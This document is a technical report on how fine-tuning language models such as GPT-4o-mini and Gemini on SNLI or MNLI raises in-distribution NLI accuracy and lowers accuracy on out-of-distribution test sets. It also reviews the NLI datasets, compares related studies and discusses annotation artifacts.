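# Fine-tuning language models on natural language inference: accuracy gained on the training distribution and lost outside it

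## Natural language inference, its datasets and how models are adapted to it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one short text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labelled entailment, because anyone who accepts the premise will also accept the hypothesis. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labelled neutral, because it may or may not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labelled contradiction. All four sentences come from the instructions for the people who wrote the dataset in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015).

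NLI uses a looser standard than logical entailment. A premise entails a hypothesis if an ordinary reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. A logician would object to some of the labels above. The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same scene, because nothing in the premise rules out other pets on a couch somewhere. The entailment depends on knowledge that the premise does not contain, namely that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors.

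That standard doesn't settle whether the two sentences must describe the same event. If they need not, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" are neutral, because they may concern different boats, and almost nothing except a sweeping universal claim can contradict another sentence. If they must, the boat sentences contradict each other, but so do a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court and one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues, who give these examples, reduced the problem by having the premise and hypothesis describe the same photograph. Other datasets use texts that don't describe photographs, and their labellers may separate the labels slightly differently. A model can therefore lose accuracy on a new test set because it draws bad inferences there or because it learned another dataset's labelling conventions.

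In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, on 10,000 of Bowman's pairs. Accuracy on that dataset's test set rose from 85.02% to 92.47%, but average accuracy on six harder NLI test sets from other sources (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data) fell from 64.75% to 59.62%. Why does training on one dataset reduce accuracy on others, and how can a developer avoid the loss without giving up the gain?

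### The making of SNLI and MNLI

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of roughly 160,000 captions for 30,000 images. This produced 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 each for the test and development sets. The three labels occur in nearly equal shares. The sentences are short, about 14 tokens for a premise and 8 for a hypothesis.

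Four more workers labelled each pair in a tenth of the dataset, and any label that at least three of the five people chose became the official one. This gave 98% of these pairs an official label, though all five people agreed on only 58%. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral and 0.77 for contradiction.

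Captions describe visible scenes, so words like "yesterday", "know" or "should" hardly matter in them. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, set out to fix this by applying the same procedure to different text. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten sources that include telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fundraising letters, the report of the 9/11 Commission and fiction. The premises average 22 words, which is longer than the captions. The training data covers only five of the ten genres. The "matched" test material covers the same five, and the "mismatched" material covers the other five.

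Agreement among labellers was almost the same as for SNLI. The instructions were so similar that *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) treats the three labels as defined the same way in both datasets. In both, people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label and fell into habits of wording that a model can exploit.

### The test sets

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by showing crowdworkers a passage and a target label and asking for a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's prediction immediately and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other workers then checked the successful attempts, and only those that passed went into the test sets.

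In round 1, workers tried to fool BERT-Large trained on SNLI and MNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues used several versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added items from previous rounds to its training data. The three test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items. BERT-Large scores zero on the first because that set contains only items it got wrong. The RoBERTa models used in round 3 score 20.4% on that round's test set, where guessing gives 33%. Because the workers faced a changing group of models, Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers found weaknesses of the whole model class. A low ANLI score from a BERT or RoBERTa model therefore partly reflects how the items were chosen.

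GPT-3, an early OpenAI text generator, wrote most of *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022). Liu and colleagues first trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and selected the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. They grouped each of these with four similar examples and had GPT-3 write new pairs on the same pattern. They kept the half of the new pairs on which the RoBERTa model's confidence was likely to vary most, and two crowdworkers labelled each remaining pair, occasionally revising it. WANLI has 107,885 pairs, 5,000 of them for testing, and only 15% of the test pairs are contradictions. When the two workers left a pair unrevised but chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one of the labels at random, which limits the score any model can reach in practice.

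INLI covers what a text implies as well as what it states. An explicit entailment follows from the wording of the premise, while an implied one also depends on something else, such as world knowledge or a convention of conversation. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, built INLI from four existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. They had Google's Gemini-Pro turn each entry into a premise with an implied entailment, then rework that hypothesis into an explicit entailment, a neutral statement and a contradiction. The dataset has 10,000 premises and 40,000 hypotheses. Implied entailments are rare in the older datasets. Using a classifier trained to detect them, Havaldar and colleagues estimated their share at 9.33% in SNLI and 3.68% in MNLI.

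Stacey and colleagues split INLI into INLI-I, which contains the implied entailments, and INLI-NLI, which contains the rest, with explicit entailments labelled simply as entailments. The correct answer for every item in INLI-I is therefore "entailment", so a model that always predicts it would score 100%. A low score means that the model requires more explicit support for an entailment than the dataset's definition does.

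Two other datasets come from related tasks. FEVER-NLI is a fact-checking dataset in which the premise is retrieved evidence and the hypothesis is a claim. SciTail comes from science question answering.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) explain in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that HANS, a diagnostic set for syntax, targets three rules of thumb that a model could pick up from MNLI. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. Under the subsequence rule, it entails any unbroken stretch of its words, and under the constituent rule, any complete phrase in its parse tree. For each rule, HANS contains items on which the rule gives the right answer and items on which it fails. A model that relies on the rules answers "entailment" to all of them.

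Stacey and colleagues built COPA-NLI from Balanced-COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Each hypothesis states that one candidate cause (or effect) of the premise is more likely than the other. Every item appears a second time with the candidates swapped and the label reversed.

| Test set | Source of the text | An item, paraphrased, and its label | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | Wikipedia passages | A car rental firm has its headquarters in Clayton, Missouri → its main location is in Missouri: entailment | Challenge-OOD |
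| ANLI round 2 | Wikipedia passages | A Hong Kong director was born on 23 May → she was born in winter: contradiction | Challenge-OOD |
| ANLI round 3 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides | A rugby crowd chanted the name of a goose on the pitch → the crowd believed they knew its name: entailment | Challenge-OOD |
| WANLI | GPT-3, imitating MNLI pairs | 1 percent of the seats were vacant → 99 percent were occupied: entailment | Challenge-OOD |
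| INLI-I | Gemini-Pro, from dialogues and social norms | Whispers follow Mrs. Lopez as she litters her own lawn → her neighbours dislike the neglect: entailment | Challenge-OOD |
| COPA-NLI | Questions about cause and effect | An item came in bubble wrap → "It was fragile" is a likelier cause than "It was small": entailment | Challenge-OOD |
| INLI-NLI | As for INLI-I | Same premise about Mrs. Lopez → the neighbours gossiped quietly: entailment | Standard-OOD |
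| FEVER-NLI | Claims and retrieved evidence | *Savages* is an American film → it was exclusively German: contradiction | Standard-OOD |
| SciTail | Science questions and texts | Estimate the pH of some substances → a pH above 7 indicates a base: neutral | Standard-OOD |
| HANS | Short constructed sentences | The doctor visited the lawyer → the lawyer visited the doctor: non-entailment | Not in either group |

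The last column uses the grouping of Stacey and colleagues, who call a test set Challenge-OOD if GPT-4o-mini scores below 70% on it after fine-tuning on SNLI, and Standard-OOD otherwise. The two halves of MNLI complete the Standard-OOD group. Each group's score is the unweighted average of its test-set scores, so ANLI round 1, with 1,000 items, counts as much as WANLI, with 5,000.

Some of these datasets, including HANS and COPA-NLI, have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while a model trained on SNLI or MNLI chooses among three. On HANS, McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Confusing those two labels then no longer counts as an error, and the score for guessing rises to 50%, so 60% on COPA-NLI is a much weaker result than 60% on ANLI, which has three labels.

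### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

McCoy and colleagues call a test set in-distribution (ID) if its examples are new but come from the same distribution as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. For NLI, a distribution is effectively a source of text plus a procedure for writing and labelling the hypotheses. In this report, robustness means accuracy on OOD test sets, not resistance to deliberate attacks.

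Whether a dataset is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training data. For a model trained on SNLI, the SNLI test set is ID and MNLI is OOD, and the reverse is true for a model trained on MNLI. Williams and colleagues compared the two using ESIM, a neural network from before BERT. ESIM scored 86.7% on the SNLI test set when trained on SNLI and 60.7% when trained on MNLI. The MNLI-trained network scored 72.3% on MNLI's matched genres, which were in its training data, and 72.1% on the five mismatched genres, which were not. Its accuracy barely changed on unfamiliar genres, yet it was 26 points behind the SNLI-trained network on SNLI's photo captions. That is a little surprising, since Williams and colleagues describe SNLI as something a user could add to MNLI as one more genre.

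Stacey and colleagues use the terms in the same relative way. In their main experiments, they train on SNLI and count both halves of MNLI as OOD. In a second series, they train on MNLI, and SNLI replaces both halves of MNLI among the OOD sets.

For commercial models, "out-of-distribution" means only that the test data differs from the fine-tuning examples. The provider may not disclose the model's earlier training data, which Stacey and colleagues acknowledge may have included some of the test sets.

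### Ways of adapting a model

This research uses two kinds of model. An encoder model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, processes the premise and hypothesis together, so each word's representation can depend on every other word, before or after it. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-4o-mini, Gemini, OPT or OLMo, generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. Both kinds acquire most of their abilities in pretraining on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

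To predict a label, an encoder model usually needs a new classifier head. The model condenses a premise and hypothesis into a vector *h* of length *d*, and the head computes three scores, *s* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a 3 × *d* matrix and *b* is a vector of three numbers. The probability of label *y* is exp(*s*<sub>y</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>) over all three labels. Training adjusts the head, and usually the rest of the model, to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT this way for three passes through MNLI.

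The head of a BERT classifier starts with random weights, so before fine-tuning the model can only guess, and it has no meaningful score to compare with its score afterwards.

Autoregressive models already have a final layer, the language-model head, that assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A developer can replace this head with a classifier head, or keep it and train the model on the premise, the hypothesis and the question written out as text, so that it gives a high probability to the correct label, "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". With the original head, no part of the model is trained from scratch, and the model can be tested on the task before fine-tuning, which makes it possible to tell whether fine-tuning lowered its accuracy.

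Fine-tuning need not change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix *M* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *M* + *BA*. If *M* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, which leaves 65,536 numbers to train. *B* usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The method saves memory and limits the changes that training can make.

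In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user gives the model a prompt containing instructions, a few solved examples and a new pair to label. The examples may show only labels, or they may also include a chain of thought, which is the reasoning that leads to the label. When they do, the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Below, an untuned model is one that has not been fine-tuned on NLI and works from a prompt like this.

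The last way to adapt a model is to fine-tune it through a provider's programming interface (API). The provider (OpenAI, Google or Cohere) keeps the weights, and the customer uploads examples and pays for the training, which is about $5 for 10,000 NLI examples on GPT-4o-mini. The customer can adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Stacey and colleagues used the defaults, which were two passes for GPT-4o-mini, one for Cohere's Command R and thirteen for Gemini-2.0-Flash. The customer cannot change the training objective or watch how predictions change during training. Answer probabilities were available from GPT-4o-mini but not from the other two models. Many remedies for poor robustness require this kind of access, so customers without it are mostly limited to choosing better training examples.

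GPT-4o-mini's scores before and after fine-tuning come from two of these methods. Stacey and colleagues prompted the untuned model with three solved examples, each with a chain of thought, but fine-tuned it through the API without training it to write out its reasoning. The two sets of scores therefore come from models that differ both in their weights and in whether they were set up to reason before answering.

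## How much fine-tuning gains and loses

Stacey and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs, less than 2% of the SNLI training data. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the scores, because out-of-distribution accuracy can vary a lot between training runs. They also fine-tuned Cohere's Command R but didn't report its accuracy before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether that model lost accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points.

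| Test set | GPT-4o-mini, untuned | Fine-tuned | Change | Gemini 2.0 Flash, untuned | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 85.02 | 92.47 | +7.45 | 82.39 | 92.61 | +10.22 |
| ANLI round 1 | 77.00 | 65.98 | −11.02 | 79.70 | 72.68 | −7.02 |
| ANLI round 2 | 63.90 | 58.10 | −5.80 | 71.50 | 64.10 | −7.40 |
| ANLI round 3 | 58.33 | 55.38 | −2.95 | 67.08 | 61.45 | −5.63 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.60 | 56.20 | −7.40 | 92.30 | 75.76 | −16.54 |
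| INLI-I | 60.80 | 61.42 | +0.62 | 85.10 | 58.82 | −26.28 |
| WANLI | 64.88 | 60.62 | −4.26 | 65.42 | 62.61 | −2.81 |
| **Challenge-OOD average** | 64.75 | 59.62 | −5.13 | 76.85 | 65.90 | −10.95 |
| MNLI matched | 84.62 | 86.93 | +2.31 | 83.24 | 88.30 | +5.06 |
| MNLI mismatched | 85.09 | 87.24 | +2.15 | 82.45 | 88.54 | +6.09 |
| FEVER-NLI | 73.53 | 71.21 | −2.32 | 72.90 | 71.56 | −1.34 |
| SciTail | 84.62 | 72.55 | −12.07 | 72.58 | 73.42 | +0.84 |
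| INLI-NLI | 87.30 | 80.21 | −7.09 | 84.60 | 85.09 | +0.49 |
| **Standard-OOD average** | 83.03 | 79.63 | −3.40 | 79.15 | 81.38 | +2.23 |

On SNLI, fine-tuning cut GPT-4o-mini's error rate from 15.0% to 7.5% and Gemini's from 17.6% to 7.4%. On the eleven other datasets, GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy on eight and Gemini on seven. Average accuracy across all eleven fell by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for Gemini.

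GPT-4o-mini and Gemini differ less than their group averages suggest. On average, Gemini lost twice as much as GPT-4o-mini on the hard (Challenge-OOD) data and gained on easier data. But two of the six Challenge sets, COPA-NLI and INLI-I, account for about 65% of Gemini's Challenge-OOD loss. On the other four (the three ANLI rounds and WANLI), GPT-4o-mini lost 6.0 points on average and Gemini lost 5.7.

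Every INLI-I item is an entailment, so Gemini answered "entailment" for 85% of the items before fine-tuning and 59% afterwards. Its accuracy on INLI-NLI, which has the same premises, barely changed, so it probably still understood the premises as well as before but required more explicit support to label a hypothesis an entailment. Untuned Gemini also scored 24 points higher than untuned GPT-4o-mini on INLI-I, perhaps because an earlier Gemini model wrote the hypotheses and the two Gemini models judge similarly what a text implies. If so, Gemini's score had more room to fall because it started unusually high.

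On COPA-NLI, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 63.6% before fine-tuning to 56.2% afterwards. Gemini's fell further, from 92.3% to 75.8%, but was still much higher than GPT-4o-mini's.

Both models improved on MNLI, whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote under almost the same instructions as SNLI's. MNLI's two halves are two of the five Standard sets, and they raise the Standard average considerably. Over the nine other OOD sets, the mean change is −5.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and −7.3 for Gemini.

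Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Across the five GPT-4o-mini runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on SNLI and 0.8 on ANLI round 1, but 3.4 on SciTail and 4.3 on INLI-I. The gain of 0.62 points on INLI-I is well within the variation between runs, but the losses on ANLI round 1 and SciTail are far too large for it to explain.

### The effect of more training examples

Stacey and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 and 20,000 SNLI pairs.

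| SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD | SciTail alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 | 84.62 |
| 5,000 | 92.18 | 59.71 | 80.95 | 76.54 |
| 10,000 | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 | 72.55 |
| 20,000 | 92.78 | 59.57 | 79.18 | 69.65 |

As the training set grows from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs, accuracy rises slightly on SNLI, stays flat on Challenge-OOD and falls on Standard-OOD. Stacey and colleagues state the reverse in their caption, that more examples improved robustness and lowered SNLI accuracy. This must be a slip, since it contradicts both the numbers and their own discussion.

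Most of the change came with the first 5,000 pairs. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 pairs raised its accuracy on SNLI by 7.2 points and lowered it on Challenge-OOD by 5.0, compared with 7.8 and 5.2 for 20,000 pairs. The additional 15,000 pairs added 0.6 points on SNLI but lowered accuracy on Standard-OOD by 1.8. SciTail accounts for more than three quarters of that drop, and the other four Standard sets lost only half a point on average.

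A developer who expects varied data would therefore do better with 5,000 SNLI pairs than with 20,000. Fewer might be better still, but Stacey and colleagues didn't test any size between zero and 5,000, where nearly all of the gain and most of the loss occur.

### Training on MNLI instead

When Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MNLI pairs instead of SNLI, it lost accuracy on different test sets. Its Challenge-OOD average fell to 56.76%, 8.0 points below the untuned model and 2.9 below the SNLI-trained one. It scored 50.08% on COPA-NLI, no better than guessing, and 47.10% on INLI-I.

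It did much better on the easier sets. Accuracy on SciTail, which SNLI training had lowered by 12 points, was 85.58%, a point higher than before fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on FEVER-NLI and 1.3 points on INLI-NLI, and it rose by 0.7 points on WANLI, which is modeled on MNLI.

The MNLI-trained model also scored 91.38% on SNLI, only 1.1 points below the model trained on SNLI itself. GPT-4o-mini can therefore get about 85% of its improvement on SNLI without training on any SNLI pairs. That part of the improvement may come from the labelling standard that SNLI and MNLI share, which the model can learn from either dataset, but it can't come from familiarity with photo captions. The reverse transfer is weaker. SNLI training raised accuracy on the matched half of MNLI by 2.3 points, compared with 6.1 points for MNLI training.

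### Lost robustness or lost reasoning?

The untuned model had three worked examples in its prompt and wrote out its reasoning, while the fine-tuned model gave the label directly. Any difference in accuracy could come from the new weights, the missing reasoning or both.

Let *A*(weights, format) be accuracy with a given set of weights and a given answer format. The measured change is then the sum of two effects:

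*A*(tuned, direct) − *A*(untuned, reasoning) = [*A*(tuned, direct) − *A*(untuned, direct)] + [*A*(untuned, direct) − *A*(untuned, reasoning)]

The first bracket is the effect of training when both models answer directly, and the second is the effect of taking away the untuned model's reasoning. For GPT-4o-mini on Challenge-OOD, the total is −5.13 points. Fine-tuning caused almost none of that drop if the untuned model would lose 5 points by answering directly, and all of it if the untuned model would lose nothing. The gain on SNLI is uncertain for the same reason, since written reasoning may help or hurt the untuned model there too.

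The most useful control would prompt the untuned model with the same three examples, with their reasoning deleted. This would measure the missing term, *A*(untuned, direct), without any training. A second control would fine-tune the model on examples that include reasoning and let it write out its reasoning at test time, as the untuned model does.

Asking the existing fine-tuned model to reason may not work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b on classification tasks and asked it to write summaries and questions. It mostly produced classification labels and scored close to zero for overlap with the reference texts. With reworded prompts, a model trained to classify product reviews began to produce summaries but still failed to write questions.

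All the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini answer without reasoning first, so a lack of reasoning can't explain the differences between them. On SciTail, the MNLI-trained version scores 13 points higher than the SNLI-trained one, and accuracy falls by 7 points as the SNLI training set grows from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs. Much of the SciTail loss must therefore come from what the model learned in training.

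The results differ on ANLI round 1, where every fine-tuned baseline scores between 65.9% and 68.7%, whatever the source or number of its training examples, while the untuned model scores 77%. This pattern would appear if answering without reasoning lowered accuracy by a fixed amount, or if fine-tuning did all its damage within the first 5,000 examples. Only the control run can distinguish these explanations.

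Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to give direct answers to 10,000 maths problems from one dataset and tested it on seven others. Average accuracy rose from 15.86% to 19.11%. Nearly all of the rise came from one dataset, MinervaMath, and the other six hardly changed on average. The untuned model scored only 22.73% on MATH500, which suggests that it was answering without working through the problems. If so, the answer format was the same before and after fine-tuning, and there was no general loss of accuracy. But the result may not apply to NLI, because maths problems have no labelling conventions like those of NLI.

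### Other weaknesses in the comparison

Stacey and colleagues tested the untuned GPT-4o-mini with a single seed, so it isn't known how much its scores would vary between runs. That variation is unlikely to explain a fall of 11 points, but it could explain changes of two or three.

The grouping of the test sets depends on GPT-4o-mini's scores after fine-tuning, so a large loss can push a set into the Challenge group and inflate that group's average loss. ANLI round 1 is a clear example, since GPT-4o-mini's score on it fell from 77.00% to 65.98% after fine-tuning.

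Grouping the test sets by untuned scores would move only ANLI round 1. GPT-4o-mini would then lose 4.0 points on Challenge-OOD and 4.7 on Standard-OOD, so its loss would no longer be larger on the harder group. Gemini would still show the original pattern, losing 11.7 points on Challenge-OOD and gaining 0.7 on Standard-OOD. The claim that fine-tuning mainly hurts performance on hard data therefore depends on Gemini's results, largely those on COPA-NLI and INLI-I.

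The two models are also difficult to compare because Gemini trained for longer. It made thirteen passes through the data, or 130,000 examples counting repeats, while GPT-4o-mini made two passes, or 20,000 examples. Gemini's larger losses on COPA-NLI and INLI-I may reflect the longer training rather than the model itself. Training Gemini for two passes would test this.

### Studies that found no loss

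Earlier studies compared in-context learning (prompting with examples) with fine-tuning, but often used very different models for each. Some compared GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, or weights) to a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (350 million) and concluded that in-context learning was more robust. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) compared the two methods using the same model and the same number of examples for both. It tested seven sizes of OPT, an open model family, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

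In their main experiment, Mosbach and colleagues gave each model 16 examples, either in its prompt or as training data for 40 passes. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples. The examples came from MNLI, without its neutral pairs, or from RTE, an older NLI dataset with two labels. For the OOD test, they used the part of HANS in which the hypothesis consists of words from the premise. Neither version of the model wrote out any reasoning. Instead, the researchers compared the probabilities each version gave to "Yes" and "No".

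At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points better on HANS. In smaller models, the two methods were within about 3 points of each other. At 30 billion parameters, they were level after training on MNLI, and fine-tuning was 2 points worse after training on RTE. These figures use the checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) with the best in-distribution accuracy.

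Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning beats in-context learning in the 30-billion-parameter model. Their main plots support this more strongly, but they chose the checkpoints in those plots by their HANS scores, which gives fine-tuning an advantage that a developer without labelled out-of-distribution data wouldn't have. Such a developer may need to label only a few examples, since 50 from HANS were enough to identify the good checkpoints in the paper's test with the 13-billion-parameter model.

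They also found that the larger models became more accurate on HANS as the number of training examples rose to 128. This needn't conflict with GPT-4o-mini's results, which begin at 5,000 examples, because a model may first learn what the task is and only later learn the peculiarities of one dataset.

HANS is a narrow test, however. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT models on 128 examples and tested them on seven out-of-distribution datasets. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with similar wording, where guessing gives 50%. They don't report scores from before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning lowered accuracy.

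Yang and colleagues used much more training data, fine-tuning Llama-2-7b on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 MNLI pairs. They tested it on RTE and GPTNLI, a set of pairs generated with GPT-3, and compared it with the untuned model, which they gave up to seven solved examples. As in Mosbach's experiment, both models answered directly, and the researchers took the label with the highest probability. The fine-tuned models consistently did better on both OOD sets.

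They found the same for detecting paraphrases but the opposite for writing summaries and questions, where fine-tuning reduced accuracy on new datasets. Their explanation is that a classifier chooses from the same few labels on any dataset, while the right kind of summary varies from one dataset to another. This is plausible but incomplete for NLI, because GPT-4o-mini chose among the same labels and still lost accuracy.

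### A study in which prompting generalised better

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They taught the model invented facts, either by fine-tuning it or by putting all or much of the training data in the prompt, then tested it on conclusions that followed from those facts. They scored the possible answers by their probability, so here too the model wrote no reasoning.

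One dataset contains 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. In training, some of the names always come before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", and the model is then tested on identifying those names from their descriptions. With the dataset in its prompt, Gemini answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, because it always chose other names that had followed a description in training.

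Another dataset, which resembles NLI more closely, consists of 69 syllogisms about made-up things. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned Gemini did better than chance on these conclusions, but prompted Gemini did much better.

In Lampinen's experiments, the prompted model can look up the facts in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model has to recall them from its weights. In ordinary NLI, however, both models receive the premise as input. Fine-tuning only has to teach the model which label to give, so a failure to recall and combine facts doesn't predict a failure at NLI.

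Lampinen and colleagues' preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure is closer in this respect, because the model had to apply learned rules to new inputs. In-context learning did better there too, especially with few examples. But the procedure was unfamiliar to that model, whereas GPT-4o-mini could already do NLI reasonably well with three examples.

### Why the studies disagree

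| Study | Model | Fine-tuning data | Untuned model's prompt | OOD result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 SNLI pairs | 3 examples with reasoning | Worse on most of 11 sets |
| Mosbach and colleagues | OPT, up to 30 billion parameters | 16 MNLI or RTE pairs | 16 examples, labels only | Similar or better on HANS |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | 2,000 to 6,000 MNLI pairs | Up to 7 examples, labels only | Better on RTE and GPTNLI |
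| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Invented facts and rules | All or much of the training data | Usually worse |

The number of examples can explain only part of the disagreement. It may explain why Mosbach and colleagues saw no damage after 16 examples. But Yang and colleagues still found an improvement with up to 6,000, while GPT-4o-mini had lost 5 points on Challenge-OOD by 5,000 examples.

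The ability of the untuned model probably matters more. With 16 examples in its prompt, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 71.4% on the two-label version of MNLI, where guessing gives 50%. Untuned GPT-4o-mini scored about 85% on the full three-label version. Most of the OPT models were also close to guessing on HANS when prompted with MNLI examples. Fine-tuning can't lower a model's accuracy much if it is already close to guessing, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini started with accuracy high enough to fall a long way.

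The measured loss also depends on the test sets. Yang and colleagues trained on MNLI. GPT-4o-mini trained on MNLI kept its accuracy on most of the easier sets and on the GPT-3-written pairs in WANLI, and it might have shown no loss on RTE and GPTNLI either. Its accuracy fell on ANLI, COPA-NLI and INLI-I, which Yang and colleagues didn't use.

The prompt is the hardest factor to assess. Only Stacey and colleagues let the untuned model write out its reasoning, but they also used the strongest models in the NLI comparisons, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from that of model ability. Prompting GPT-4o-mini without reasoning would separate them. If it still beat its fine-tuned version on the eleven OOD sets, the untuned model's ability would better explain the disagreement.

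Stacey and colleagues published their results in March 2026, but GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025. If stronger untuned models have more accuracy to lose outside the training distribution, the same fine-tuning on SNLI could reduce a current model's accuracy there more than it reduced that of either of these models.

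## What the training data teaches: shortcuts and labelling habits

GPT-4o-mini lost 12 points on SciTail after training on SNLI but gained one after training on MNLI. The choice of training data therefore matters, and it could lower accuracy on other datasets in two ways. Crowdworkers leave clues to the label in the wording of their hypotheses, and a model that relies on those clues will make mistakes wherever they don't hold. Labellers also have habits for settling borderline cases, and a model that learns one group's habits will lose accuracy on data labelled by a group with different habits.

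### Clues in the hypothesis

Workers writing SNLI hypotheses from photo captions can use a shortcut for each label. For a sentence that is definitely true, they can make the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For one that might be true, they can invent a reason or detail. For one that is false, they can negate the caption or say that the people in it are asleep. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues argue in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that such habits explain why certain words tend to appear with certain labels, a pattern they call annotation artifacts.

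To measure how much a hypothesis's wording reveals about its label, Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier, fastText, looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On the two halves of MNLI it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while the most common label would give about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. Because neither model saw the premises, their scores can't be the result of inference.

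The percentages below are Poliak's, and give the share of a word's occurrences in SNLI hypotheses that have the label.

| Label | Typical words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument (90%), least (90%), humans (88%) | Replace specific things and exact numbers with general ones |
| Neutral | tall (93%), competition (88%), because (83%) | Add a detail, a purpose or a cause |
| Contradiction | nobody (100%), asleep (91%), cat (84%) | Deny the scene or replace what is in it |

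"Cat" is probably on the list because many of the photographs show dogs. Some of the other words may come from the instructions. Bowman and colleagues gave their workers the sample entailment "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of SNLI entailments. The sample neutral sentence included a purpose, "to catch a stick".

Hypothesis length is also a clue to the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. No single word appears in many hypotheses, so the classifier's success depends on many small clues, and deleting a short list of words wouldn't remove them.

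Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and found much weaker clues in most of the five whose labellers only judged ready-made pairs. On three of those five, a network that saw only the hypothesis did no better than always choosing the most common label. On SciTail, another of the five, it scored 66.6%, against 60.0% for the most common label. A high score without the premise can also come from knowledge of the world rather than careless writing, and such knowledge may well carry over to other data. The network reached 86.6% on a dataset that researchers had generated from templates, partly because anyone can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false.

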